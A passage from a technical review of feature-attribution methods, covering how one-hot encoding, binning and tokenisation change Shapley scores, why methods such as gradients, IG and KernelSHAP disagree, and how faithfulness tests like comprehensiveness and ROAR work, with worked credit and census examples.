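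The columns for a, b and c score 19/72, 7/72 and 7/72. Their sum is 11/24, less than the 1/2 that the undivided category scored. Columns b and c receive 42% of that sum, although the applicant belongs to neither category. Learning that someone doesn't own a home makes renting more likely, so the scores for b and c aren't a calculation error.

Analysts often leave out one of the columns because the others determine it, a practice known as dummy encoding. The choice of column changes the scores again:

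| Encoding of housing | X | Column a | Column b | Column c | Housing total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 0.333 | – | – | – | 0.500 |
| Three one-hot columns | 0.375 | 0.264 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.458 |
| Column c left out | 0.347 | 0.431 | 0.056 | – | 0.486 |
| Column a left out | 0.306 | – | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.528 |

All four rows explain the same prediction for the same applicant, and the scores in each row add up to 5/6. In the last row, all the credit for housing goes to kinds of housing that the applicant doesn't have.

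### Treating the columns as one feature

People commonly add up the column scores and report the total as the category's score. Amoukou and colleagues show that this is generally wrong. In the example, adding gives housing 11/24 instead of 1/2, and X keeps its altered score of 3/8. Completeness fixes the overall total, so any error in the housing score comes with an equal and opposite error in the sum of the other scores.

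They fix this by treating the columns as one player, so the columns always join a coalition together. The only coalitions are then the empty one, X alone, housing alone, and both. These have the same values as before the encoding, so the scores return to 1/3 and 1/2. Amoukou and colleagues prove this for a model with one encoded categorical feature and one other feature. In a table with several categorical features, the analyst has to group the columns of every one at the same time. Otherwise the columns of an ungrouped feature still count as separate players and affect the other scores.

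The easiest way to do this is to keep the encoding inside the function that calls the model, as Patel and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* do. This also saves computation, because Patel's 12 readable columns have 4,096 coalitions, while the 106 encoded columns have about 8 × 10³¹. TreeSHAP can't use this approach directly, because it works on the trees' internal splits, which use the encoded columns. Amoukou and colleagues noted in 2022 that adding up the scores was the only way to handle categories with TreeSHAP, and they published a package that groups the columns instead.

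To see how much the difference matters, they simulated a linear model with three continuous features, whose coefficients depended on a category with three values. For one observation, the category's total changed sign with the encoding. The errors were large for almost all of the 1,000 observations, and dummy encoding did much worse than one-hot encoding. In the housing example, however, both dummy encodings come closer to the right total than one-hot encoding does, so neither encoding is reliably more accurate.

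Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, also compared the two calculations on census data. They trained a random forest on four categorical features: marital status, type of employer, race and education. For one married local-government worker who had left school by fourth grade, education was important when they added up the column scores but unimportant when they grouped the columns. Across 5,000 people, the two calculations ranked the four features differently in 10% of cases. This doesn't show that the grouped ranking was accurate in those cases, because both sets of scores were computed with path-dependent TreeSHAP, which has errors of its own when features are related.

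### The Owen value

An analyst may still want a score for each category, and the Owen value from game theory provides one. It averages only over orderings in which the columns of a feature join directly after one another, with no other feature in between. For column i, it is

Owᵢ = Σ Σ [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] · [ |K|! (g − |K| − 1)! / g! ] · [ v(Q ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ K) ]

Here m is the number of groups and g is the number of columns in i's group. The sums run over every set R of other groups and every set K of other columns in i's group, and Q contains all the columns of the groups in R. A feature that was never split, such as X, is a group with one column.

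In the housing example, the Owen values are 7/24 for column a and 5/48 each for b and c. They add up to 1/2, and the value for X is still 1/3. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* proves that, under marginal replacement, the Owen values of one-hot columns always add up to the Shapley value of the original categorical feature. According to the paper, it is a common misconception that the columns' ordinary Shapley values can be added up in the same way.

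The division within the group is less certain than the total. The same paper describes another rule, the two-step Shapley value, which here gives the columns 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. These shares differ from the first rule's but still add up to 1/2. Both rules credit categories that the applicant doesn't belong to. If readers only need to know how much housing mattered, a single score for the grouped columns is enough.

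### When adding up gives the right answer

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) proves that the sum of the column scores equals the grouped score if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Suppose a model adds 0.2 for a missed payment and 0.3 for renting. The housing columns then total 0.3 · (1 − 1/3) = 0.2 with every encoding in the table above.

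These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because some interactions do no harm. In the earlier product model ab, a and b each scored 1/2 against the baseline (0, 0), and placing either one in a larger group doesn't change that. But if a model requires a late card payment, a late phone payment and renting, each scores 1/3. The two late-payment columns add up to 2/3, but as a single feature they would score 1/2. They get more credit only because the analyst recorded late payments in two columns. One-hot columns cause the same problem under conditional replacement, because the chance of renting depends on combinations of columns and the model multiplies it by X.

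Jullum and colleagues measured the gap between the two calculations on simulated data with ten features in three or five groups. For linear models, the gap grew as the features became more correlated. Adding products of two features from different groups made no difference, as the argument above predicts. But steeper terms such as a·b² produced a large gap even when the features were independent. The two calculations should agree exactly in that case, because each term still involves only two features. The researchers estimated the averages from 1,000 random draws, so sampling error may explain the gap.

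Under marginal replacement, the answer depends on how the model uses the columns. If it computes X·a and ignores the other two columns, X scores 1/3, column a scores 1/2 and the rest score zero, so the housing columns add up to the undivided category's score. A model that instead identifies renters by checking that b and c are both 0 makes the same predictions for all real applicants. But for a homeowner (b = 1) who has missed a payment, its housing columns add up to −5/18, while the undivided category scores −1/4. The totals differ because the calculation includes rows in which all three columns are 0, which this model treats as renters.

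Grouping is also useful for handcrafted columns that come from the same raw data. Jullum and colleagues note that combining 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than 10¹³. They applied grouping to a random forest that predicts car insurance claims, with groups for personal information, track record and the car. For a single mother of four who drives 27 miles to work, personal information raised the predicted risk most. But that group contains 13 features, including age and distance to work, and the score doesn't show which of them mattered. The researchers acknowledge this loss of detail and say there is no gold standard for choosing groups.

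### Binning a number

If an analyst replaces income with its logarithm and adjusts the model so that every prediction stays the same, the Shapley values stay the same too. Amoukou and colleagues prove this for all smooth, reversible transformations. Their proof doesn't cover binning, which isn't reversible because a model that receives only the bin can't distinguish the incomes in it.

Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to its output per year of age, and the background data contain people aged 30, 40, 50 and 60. The average age is 45, so under marginal replacement, age gets a score of 0.02 · (30 − 45) = −0.30 for a 30-year-old.

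An analyst now puts the two younger people in one bin and the two older people in another, and gives the model ages of 35 and 55 to represent them. The average is still 45, but the 30-year-old's score is now 0.02 · (35 − 45) = −0.20. A different bin edge, with the 30-year-old alone and the other three people represented by the age of 50, gives different scores again:

| Age | No bins | Bins at 35 and 55 | Bins at 30 and 50 |
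|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| 40 | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| 50 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 60 | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 |

The 40-year-old's score changes sign when the bin edge moves because the model receives an age of 50 instead of 35. All three sets of scores satisfy completeness, but each adds up to a different prediction. With bins at 35 and 55, the 30-year-old's score of −0.20 is correct for a model output that is 0.10 higher than the one the lender used for the decision.

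If the lender also trains the model on binned ages, the scores for the binned prediction explain the real decision. But good accuracy doesn't mean the explanations have stayed the same. Amoukou and colleagues reproduce results for random forests on 11 datasets, with error measured as one minus the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases. Limiting the trees to ten bins per feature raised the error by at most 0.02. With two bins, the error sometimes rose much more, for example from 0.01 to 0.14 in spam detection.

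### Age and race in two census surveys

Hwang and colleagues tested binning and merged categories on Virginia responses to the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. One dataset, for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, has 46,144 people and eight features, five of them categorical. The other, for predicting whether a person has public health insurance, has 25,524 people and 16 features, 13 of them categorical. The researchers used XGBoost, a gradient-boosting library, and one-hot encoded all the categories.

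They divided age into bins of equal width or bins with roughly equal numbers of people. In one set of tests, they trained a new model for each version of the data. Age became more important as the number of bins grew, both in its average score and in the share of people for whom it ranked first. With five or ten bins, its rank changed by as much as 20 places for some people. When age had ranked first without bins, it often fell three to five places.

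A feature can't move 20 places in a ranking of eight, so the ranking must list one-hot columns separately. This makes large shifts easier, since age can move past many columns that encode the same feature. The shifts also don't show that any explanation was wrong, because the researchers retrained the model each time. A model that receives only coarse age bins may rely less on age and more on other features, and its scores should reflect that.

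In other tests, the researchers trained the model on the original data and changed only the inputs to the explanation, as Patel also did. For one 22-year-old in the insurance data, age had a noticeable score because 22 is unusually young, but after binning its score was negligible. The paper describes the model as fixed in these tests, although it formally defines the method as always training the model on the transformed feature.

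To check the altered explanations, Hwang and colleagues measured what they call fidelity, the share of people for whom the scores still add up to the original yes/no prediction:

| Change to the data | Income | Health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Age in 2 bins | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| Age in 4 bins | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| Age in 7 bins | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| White / all others | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| White and Black / Asian and other | 98.1% | 98.0% |
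| White and Asian / Black and other | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| White / Black / Asian and other | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| White / Asian / Black and other | 99.7% | 99.7% |

With two age bins, about one in nine explanations for the income model pointed to the opposite outcome. This test is lenient because it only checks whether the total is on the correct side of the threshold, not how accurate the scores for age and race were. In the linear example, a score of −0.20 instead of −0.30 would usually pass.

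Hwang and colleagues list six merged encodings for race, four with two categories and two with three. In the health insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought the score for race close to zero, with a fidelity of 98.0%. They suspect that being White was a strong signal on its own and that merging it with another group diluted it. A column that merges White and Black people can't show whether a model treats them differently, so a score near zero is not evidence of equal treatment.

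The researchers also trained models that recorded race only as one group versus everyone else. The average score for race fell in every case. When the group was White people, the average fell only slightly, but race ranked first for far fewer applicants. When it was Asian people, race also rarely ranked first, but in those few cases its average score was higher than before. An average over all applicants would not show this. Another weakness is that Hwang and colleagues obtained the race scores by adding up one-hot scores, a practice that Amoukou and colleagues reject.

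A lender could deliberately choose an encoding that hides a protected feature. The researchers demonstrated this with an automated search for bin edges that lower age's rank. They recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model. An auditor who receives only the processed table can't recompute the scores from the original ages and categories.

### Word pieces, words and sentences

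Text also requires a choice about what counts as one feature, because methods often score word pieces while readers usually want scores for words or sentences. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, can score all three. It scores words by default because word pieces and special tokens are hard to interpret.

*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the SHAP scores of a word's pieces to keep the total the same, as Aghababaei and colleagues did with integrated gradients. *TokenShapley* (2025) adds up scores over the tokens of a source sentence and over the tokens of the model's response, and cites the linearity of Shapley values. Linearity justifies only the sum over the response, because each response token has its own value function and the analyst is explaining the sum of those functions. The tokens of the source sentence are instead players in the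 same game, like one-hot columns.

The number of pieces can therefore affect a word's score. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains two particular words and 0 if any part of either is missing. If both words are single tokens, each scores 1/2. If the tokeniser splits one of them into three pieces, the four tokens score 1/4 each, so the split word totals 3/4 and the other word gets 1/4. Tokenisers tend to split rare words more than common ones, so adding up token scores could favour rare words in a model like this. Scoring whole words gives each of the two words 1/2 again.

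Some researchers give a word its highest token score instead of the sum. *Learning to Explain* (2026) does this when it compares explanations with the words people marked as important. If a word's tokens score 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, the sum is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.3. The maximum doesn't grow just because a word has more tokens, but it ignores negative scores and breaks completeness.

The choice doesn't always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) scored whole examples in a prompt by taking the sum or the maximum of their token scores, and the overall trends were consistent. It also scored each example as a single unit, using the average of its token embeddings. This made little difference, except for gradient times input on one task. But an average embedding isn't a valid token, so this test isn't equivalent to removing a whole example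 and rerunning the model.

*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found a larger effect for models that classify recorded speech. Scores were much more reliable when the researchers altered whole words than when they altered short stretches of sound and combined the results into word scores. Agreement between the combined scores never exceeded 0.6, although the researchers had expected combining to smooth out small variations. Altering whole words also made the scores less sensitive to the type of input features the model used.

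Larger units also need fewer model runs. A 20-word passage has about a million coalitions of words, but if the tokeniser splits it into 30 tokens, there are about a billion coalitions of tokens. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that overly fine tokens may limit how accurately TokenSHAP can estimate Shapley values for a prompt's tokens from a fixed number of runs. This theoretical argument about sampling doesn't establish which unit is best for a given text.

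Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *CafGa* to using single words as units for long texts, because this takes too much computation and misses meanings that depend on several words. Their tool lets users divide a text into their own segments and shows how the model's output changes as segments are deleted or inserted. In a user study, people found the resulting explanations more useful than those from two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and MExGen, but this does not show that the explanations are faithful to the model. The user's choice of segments, like the choice of bins, can also affect the explanation, since a large segment can hide a single word that decided the prediction.

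## When methods disagree about the same prediction

Two attribution methods can rank the same features in opposite orders even when both are computed correctly. Suppose a lender's model computes the risk score f = 0.5·late + 0.01·age, where late is 1 if the applicant has ever paid late and 0 otherwise. The applicant is 60, the baseline is a 40-year-old, and both have paid late.

| Method | Late payment | Age |
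|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | 0 | 0.2 |

The gradient ranks late payment first because one unit of it changes the score 50 times as much as one year of age. Late payment equals its baseline value, so IG and Shapley values give it zero and assign age the whole 0.2 difference between this applicant's score and the reference score. These two methods divide that difference among the features, while the gradient measures how the score would change if a feature changed a little.

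The gradient's ranking also depends on units. If age were measured in centuries, its coefficient would be 1 and age would rank first, although no prediction would change. A gradient ranking of handcrafted columns on different scales, such as a ratio and a count, means little unless the analyst has put them on a common scale.

### Measuring agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that the sizes of scores from different methods weren't comparable. They looked instead at which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these criteria into six measures, which rank features by the absolute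 size of their scores:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts only common features that have the same position in both.
- Sign agreement counts only common features that have the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1.
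- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Here are two invented explanations of one applicant's risk score:

| Explanation | Age | Income | Missed payments | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| B | −0.40 | −0.02 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

With k = 3, the top features are age, income and missed payments in A, and age, missed payments and housing in B. Two features are in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only age has the same position, so rank agreement is 1/3. Signed rank agreement is 0 because age has opposite signs. Four of the six feature pairs are in the same order, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.67. The rank correlation is 0.4. The applicant would probably care most that age raises the risk in A and lowers it in B, but four of the six measures ignore signs.

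The values also need to be compared with chance. Two top-five lists drawn from seven features always share at least three, so feature agreement is never below 0.6, and it averages 0.71 for random rankings. Rank agreement averages only 0.14 for random rankings. It can also be 0 even when most pairs of features keep their order. For example, moving the first of five features to last place changes every position, but six of the ten pairs stay in the same order.

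### Six methods on tables and news

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, IG and SmoothGrad. One of their two tabular datasets has seven features and covers 4,937 criminal defendants whom COMPAS, a US risk-assessment tool, had rated as high or low risk. The other, German Credit, has 20 features and covers 1,000 loan applicants. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two tree-based models, and they used the gradient methods only on the first two.

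Sampling noise probably explains little of what they found. With seven features, KernelSHAP could use all 128 coalitions, and the researchers raised the sample sizes of the other methods until the scores barely changed.

For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. On every measure, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with IG. But the gradient and SmoothGrad both disagreed strongly with gradient times input and with IG.

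Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity, because a complex model is harder to approximate and each method may be wrong in its own way. Disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression. But the gradient methods split in the same way with logistic regression, whose log-odds are a weighted sum like the score in the opening example, so complexity can't be the whole explanation. Gradients have a further problem on COMPAS because four of its seven columns, including sex and race, are categories that can't change slightly.

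Agreement was lower on German Credit, which the researchers attribute to its larger number of features. Some of that drop comes from the measures themselves, because rank agreement between random rankings of 20 features averages 1/20.

For the text data, a recurrent neural network sorted news sentences into four topics. The researchers compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, compared with about 0.02 by chance. The gradient and gradient times input, which disagreed on tabular data, shared 61% of their top words. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4.

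Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) found in *Order in the Court* that agreement also depends on the model. They explained 500 test texts from each of five datasets with LIME, IG, DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a baseline back through the network) and two SHAP variants built on IG and DeepLIFT. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. τ averaged 0.43 for a recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant. Without ties, two methods would therefore put about 71% of word pairs in the same order for the recurrent network and 55% for DistilBERT, compared with 50% for random rankings.

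For one set of film reviews, τ between IG and DeepLIFT was 0.87 on the recurrent network and 0.05 on DistilBERT. The two SHAP variants both approximate Shapley values, but τ between them averaged only 0.28 over the two models, so they aren't interchangeable.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study of how people handle conflicting explanations. Their paper reports 24 participants in the introduction but 25 in the detailed account (13 from universities and 12 from industry), and the later counts also add up to 25. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions, and in 68% of the answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the appendix, the researchers had chosen, for each pair of methods, the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation, so explanations for a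 typical defendant would disagree more.

When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons were about the method's theory or publication date, another third were about whether the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. In 38% of cases, participants answered that it depends. One explained that the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline person or the model's immediate local behaviour, which is the distinction in the opening example.

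Of 19 respondents, 14 said they had encountered disagreements between methods in their own work. Seven of the 14 followed personal rules, such as preferring well-documented software, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two said they would measure faithfulness. The paper's headline figure is that 86% (12 of these 14) relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do.

### A different neighbourhood for each method

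Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods can all be described as fitting a linear model g to the original model f around the input x₀:

g* = the linear g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random changes ξ

The methods differ in how they change the input and in the loss ℓ, which measures the mismatch between g and f. For seven of them, the choices are:

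| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the input plus tiny random noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | the input plus larger random noise | slopes |
| Gradient times input | the last stretch of the line from zero to the input | slopes |
| IG from zero | the whole line from zero to the input | slopes |
| Removing one feature | the input with one feature set to zero | outputs |
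| LIME | the input with random sets of features at zero, with LIME's weights | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | the same, with Shapley weights | outputs |

This explains why the two pairs of methods agreed on COMPAS. SmoothGrad approaches the gradient as its noise shrinks, and IG approaches gradient times input as the line of points it averages over shrinks towards the input.

A feature's slope depends on the neighbourhood over which a method measures it. If a model's score is m², where m is the number of missed payments, and the applicant has missed three, the slope at the input is 6 but the average slope between 0 and 3 is 3. Both figures are correct for their range, but neither describes a change that could happen to this applicant, since a fourth missed payment would add 7 to the score and one fewer would subtract 5.

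Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem about linear explanations of nonlinear models. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve. Searching for the best explanation is therefore futile until the user specifies a neighbourhood. In their tests on a life-expectancy table, the best methods also depended on how the researchers altered the input. LIME, KernelSHAP and IG did best when they set features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise.

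The model in the opening example is linear and has the same slopes everywhere, so the disagreement comes from a multiplication, not from neighbourhoods. The gradient returns a feature's weight, while IG returns the weight times the feature's distance from the baseline. Han and colleagues confirmed this with a linear regression, where the gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights and the other methods recovered the weights times the inputs.

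They conclude that none of the eight methods is suitable for categories with more than two values. Continuous noise produces invalid values, and switching a feature on or off tests only one alternative to its current value. Their criterion is strict because it requires a method to recover the whole model whenever the model is simple enough, while many users only want to compare an applicant with a reference. They also simplify LIME, which on tables draws replacement values from bins instead of setting features to zero. Still, they identify a real gap, and one way to fill it is to try every valid value of a category, as genomics researchers do with DNA letters.

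Sarpong and Commey propose three checks before anyone reports that two methods disagree:

1. Confirm that both explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and their rules for replacing absent features.
3. Rerun each method with more samples to measure its approximation error.

The gradient and KernelSHAP fail the second check because they compute different quantities. If two methods pass all three checks, their disagreement needs another explanation.

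### Models that agree on the label

Explanations can also disagree when the method is the same but the models differ. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (March 2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, kept the test cases for which all five models predicted the same label (68.3% on average), and compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

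At least one of the top three features, the ones people would read first, differed in 76.8% of comparisons. For 200 people in the census data, the top features were typically marital status, relationship and occupation with XGBoost, and education, sex and age with logistic regression. An audit would therefore flag sex in the logistic regression but might not in XGBoost.

Thackshanaramana calls such models prediction-equivalent, but their probabilities can differ even when their labels match. Suppose two models give a defendant a 0.51 and a 0.95 probability of reoffending, and both average 0.40 over all defendants. Both label the defendant high risk, but complete scores must add up to 0.11 for the first model and 0.55 for the second. Thackshanaramana's models also gave different labels in the remaining cases. This matters because Shapley values depend on a model's outputs for many altered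 rows as well as the defendant's own. If two models returned the same number for every such row, marginal replacement with the same background data would give them identical scores. A correct method should therefore give different scores for different models.

The paper's theorem has the same limitation. It states that the gap between trees and linear models persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction. A linear model can't represent that interaction, so the theorem compares two different functions.

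The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and part of the gap may come from this difference in software. With LIME on all models, the average correlations differed by only 0.078 on five datasets, compared with 0.261 for SHAP on all 24. LIME's linear surrogate may hide some real differences, as the paper suggests, but this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the software.

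A second experiment held the training data fixed. Pairs of XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. The paper takes this as proof that the type of model is responsible for the difference. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. Neural networks retrained with different seeds are a better control. Of those pairs, 34.4% had correlations below 0.5, close to the 40.1% for pairs of one linear and one tree-based model.

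The study proposes a reliability score, the average rank correlation among several models' explanations of one case, and advises against presenting any single explanation as definitive when the score is below 0.5. In its worked example, XGBoost's top reason for a defendant is prior convictions and the logistic regression's is age. The paper gives a correlation of 0.30, but the scores it lists produce about 0.66 over the six named features. Rank correlation can therefore be above the threshold even when the models give a defendant different main reasons. If a court uses XGBoost, the logistic regression's reasons also don't explain the court's decision.

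### Attempts to remove the disagreement

Averaging the scores of several methods can produce a number with no clear meaning. In the opening example, the average of the gradient and IG is 0.25 for late payment and 0.105 for age. If the analyst first rescales each method's scores to add up to 1, the averages become 0.49 and 0.51, and age ranks first. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) uses optimisation to choose the weights of the methods for each image. The weights varied greatly from one image to the next, often over the whole range from 0 to 1, and the pattern didn't transfer between models. Averaging makes more sense for repeated runs of one method, where the differences are only sampling noise.

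Another approach splits the data into regions where the methods agree more closely. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement to interactions between features and dependence among them, both of which matter less within a well-chosen region. On hourly bicycle rentals, where the hour's effect depends on whether it is a working day, using up to eight regions reduced one disagreement caused by interactions to 4% of its original size. The disagreement between marginal and conditional replacement fell to 11%. When effects vary smoothly, the method may need so many regions that the result is hard to read.

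The agreement comes partly from changing the comparison. In the earlier model that outputs 1 only for renters who have missed a payment, the missed payment added 1/6 or 1/2, depending on whether it was added before or after housing. Among renters alone, it always adds 1/2, but housing scores zero because everyone in the region rents, so an applicant can't learn the effect of renting from that explanation.

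*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the model, training neural networks with a penalty for low correlation between gradient and IG attributions. On a California housing dataset, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty didn't include, rose from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

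To check that the explanations hadn't become meaningless, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data. On one table, LIME ranked a random column in its top five for 11.8% of cases before the change and 9.1% after. This is reassuring, but the test shows only whether the methods ignore noise, not whether they rank the useful features correctly.

The penalty also made the networks more nearly linear. A standard technique that shrinks a network's weights did too, but barely improved agreement. The model in the opening example is exactly linear, so linearity alone doesn't guarantee agreement. Consensus training also produces a new model, so it doesn't help explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

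A user can reasonably prefer one method because it measures what they want to know. An engineer studying sensitivity may want the gradient of a smooth model, while a rejected loan applicant may want a comparison with someone the lender approved. Choosing the result that looks most plausible favours explanations that confirm what the reader already believes. If methods can be chosen by their results, a lender could also try several and publish the one that ranks age lowest.

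### Agreement as evidence

Some researchers have judged new explanation methods by how well they correlate with established ones. Neely and colleagues reject this practice because a prediction may have several equally faithful rankings of its input features. If two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, there is no reason to rank either word first. Two methods can then correlate poorly because each has to put the words in a strict order, even though neither method is wrong.

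Low agreement doesn't reliably indicate a difficult case either. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, found that saliency methods agreed very little on the texts a model had learned most easily, possibly because such texts contain many clues, any of which would be enough for the model to answer correctly.

Methods can agree closely because they share assumptions. LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on unsupported inputs, so a model that behaves unusually on those inputs can mislead both in the same way. Gradient methods all rely on fractional inputs. For the earlier risk model a²b³, the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG all ranked the missed payment above renting. All six measures would therefore show perfect agreement, even though the two features play the same role for every real applicant.

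## Testing whether scores reflect the model

Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, so researchers also test explanations against the model itself. The simplest tests only run the model on altered inputs. Others require retraining the model, planting a known answer in its training data, or building the model by hand.

### Removing the top features

A removal test checks whether the output depends on the features that an explanation ranks highest. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define the two standard versions for text. Let s(x) be the model's probability for the class it predicts, and R the set of top-ranked words:

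comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words lowers the output, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words nearly preserves the output.

Suppose a sentiment model gives the review "Superb acting and never dull" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One explanation ranks "never" first, and another ranks "superb" first:

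| Top word | Output without it | Comprehensiveness | Output with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| superb | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The first explanation scores better on comprehensiveness because removing "never" makes the review call the film dull. The second scores better on sufficiency because "superb" is almost enough on its own for the model's prediction. Both explanations describe the model correctly. Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity.

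Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also depend on how the model combines features. In the earlier model that flags anyone who rents or has missed a payment, removing one feature changes nothing for an applicant who meets both conditions, so comprehensiveness for the top feature is zero whichever feature an explanation ranks first. If the model instead requires both conditions, sufficiency for the top feature is 1, the worst possible value, under either ranking. The values are therefore useful only for comparing explanations of the same prediction.

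Both measures require running the model on fragments that nobody would write. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed that models can behave oddly on such inputs. They repeatedly deleted the least important word while the prediction stayed the same. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", which would score very well on sufficiency because the model became more confident in its answer.

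Removing features can also create invalid inputs in tabular data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 32 tables in which an average of 37% of the features were categorical. They one-hot encoded the categories and then ran a test called selectivity, which replaces features with a baseline value one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. The test comes from image research, so they had to reshape each row to let the software treat every column as a pixel. If the baseline is zero, removing "rent" leaves a renter with no housing category, while removing "own" changes nothing because that column is already 0. Replacing the renter's category with another valid one avoids both problems.

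### Retraining after removal

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for images in 2019, makes the altered inputs familiar to the model:

1. Compute scores for every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of each example with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the altered training data.
4. Measure how far its accuracy falls, and compare this with the fall after removing features at random.

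The new model has seen blanked inputs in training, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed features carried information. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular methods did no better than removing features at random. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports that a later study, which repeatedly removed tokens from text for recurrent networks, concluded that how well the methods performed depended on the task.

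Because ROAR retrains the model, however, it measures which features carry information about the outcome, not which ones the original model uses. The earlier model reads only column x₁ and ignores its exact copy, x₂, so a method that gives x₁ all the credit is right. But after x₁ is removed, a new model can read x₂ and lose no accuracy, so the explanation fails ROAR's test. A method that splits the credit between the copies scores better, because removing both reduces accuracy.

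The blanks can also reveal the original model's decision. Suppose a method ranks missed payments first for everyone the model rejects and income first for everyone it approves. Removing each applicant's top-ranked value leaves missed payments blank only for rejected applicants. The new model can then predict the decision from the position of the blank, and its high accuracy wrongly suggests that the removed values didn't matter.

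Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, instead proposed training the model from the start on inputs with features removed, and then explaining that same model. Wäldchen and colleagues did something similar with hidden colours in Connect Four. The model being tested is then the one being explained, but the method requires control over training, so it can't help an auditor who has to explain a decision by a lender's existing model.

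### Planted shortcuts

A test can avoid removal altogether if the researchers already know which words the model relies on. Bastings and colleagues created this situation by planting shortcuts, which are simple rules that predict the label, in three text datasets. Two contained film reviews and one contained Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The researchers used three kinds of shortcut:

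- Single token: one of two new tokens gives the label away.
- Token in context: the new token determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both new tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

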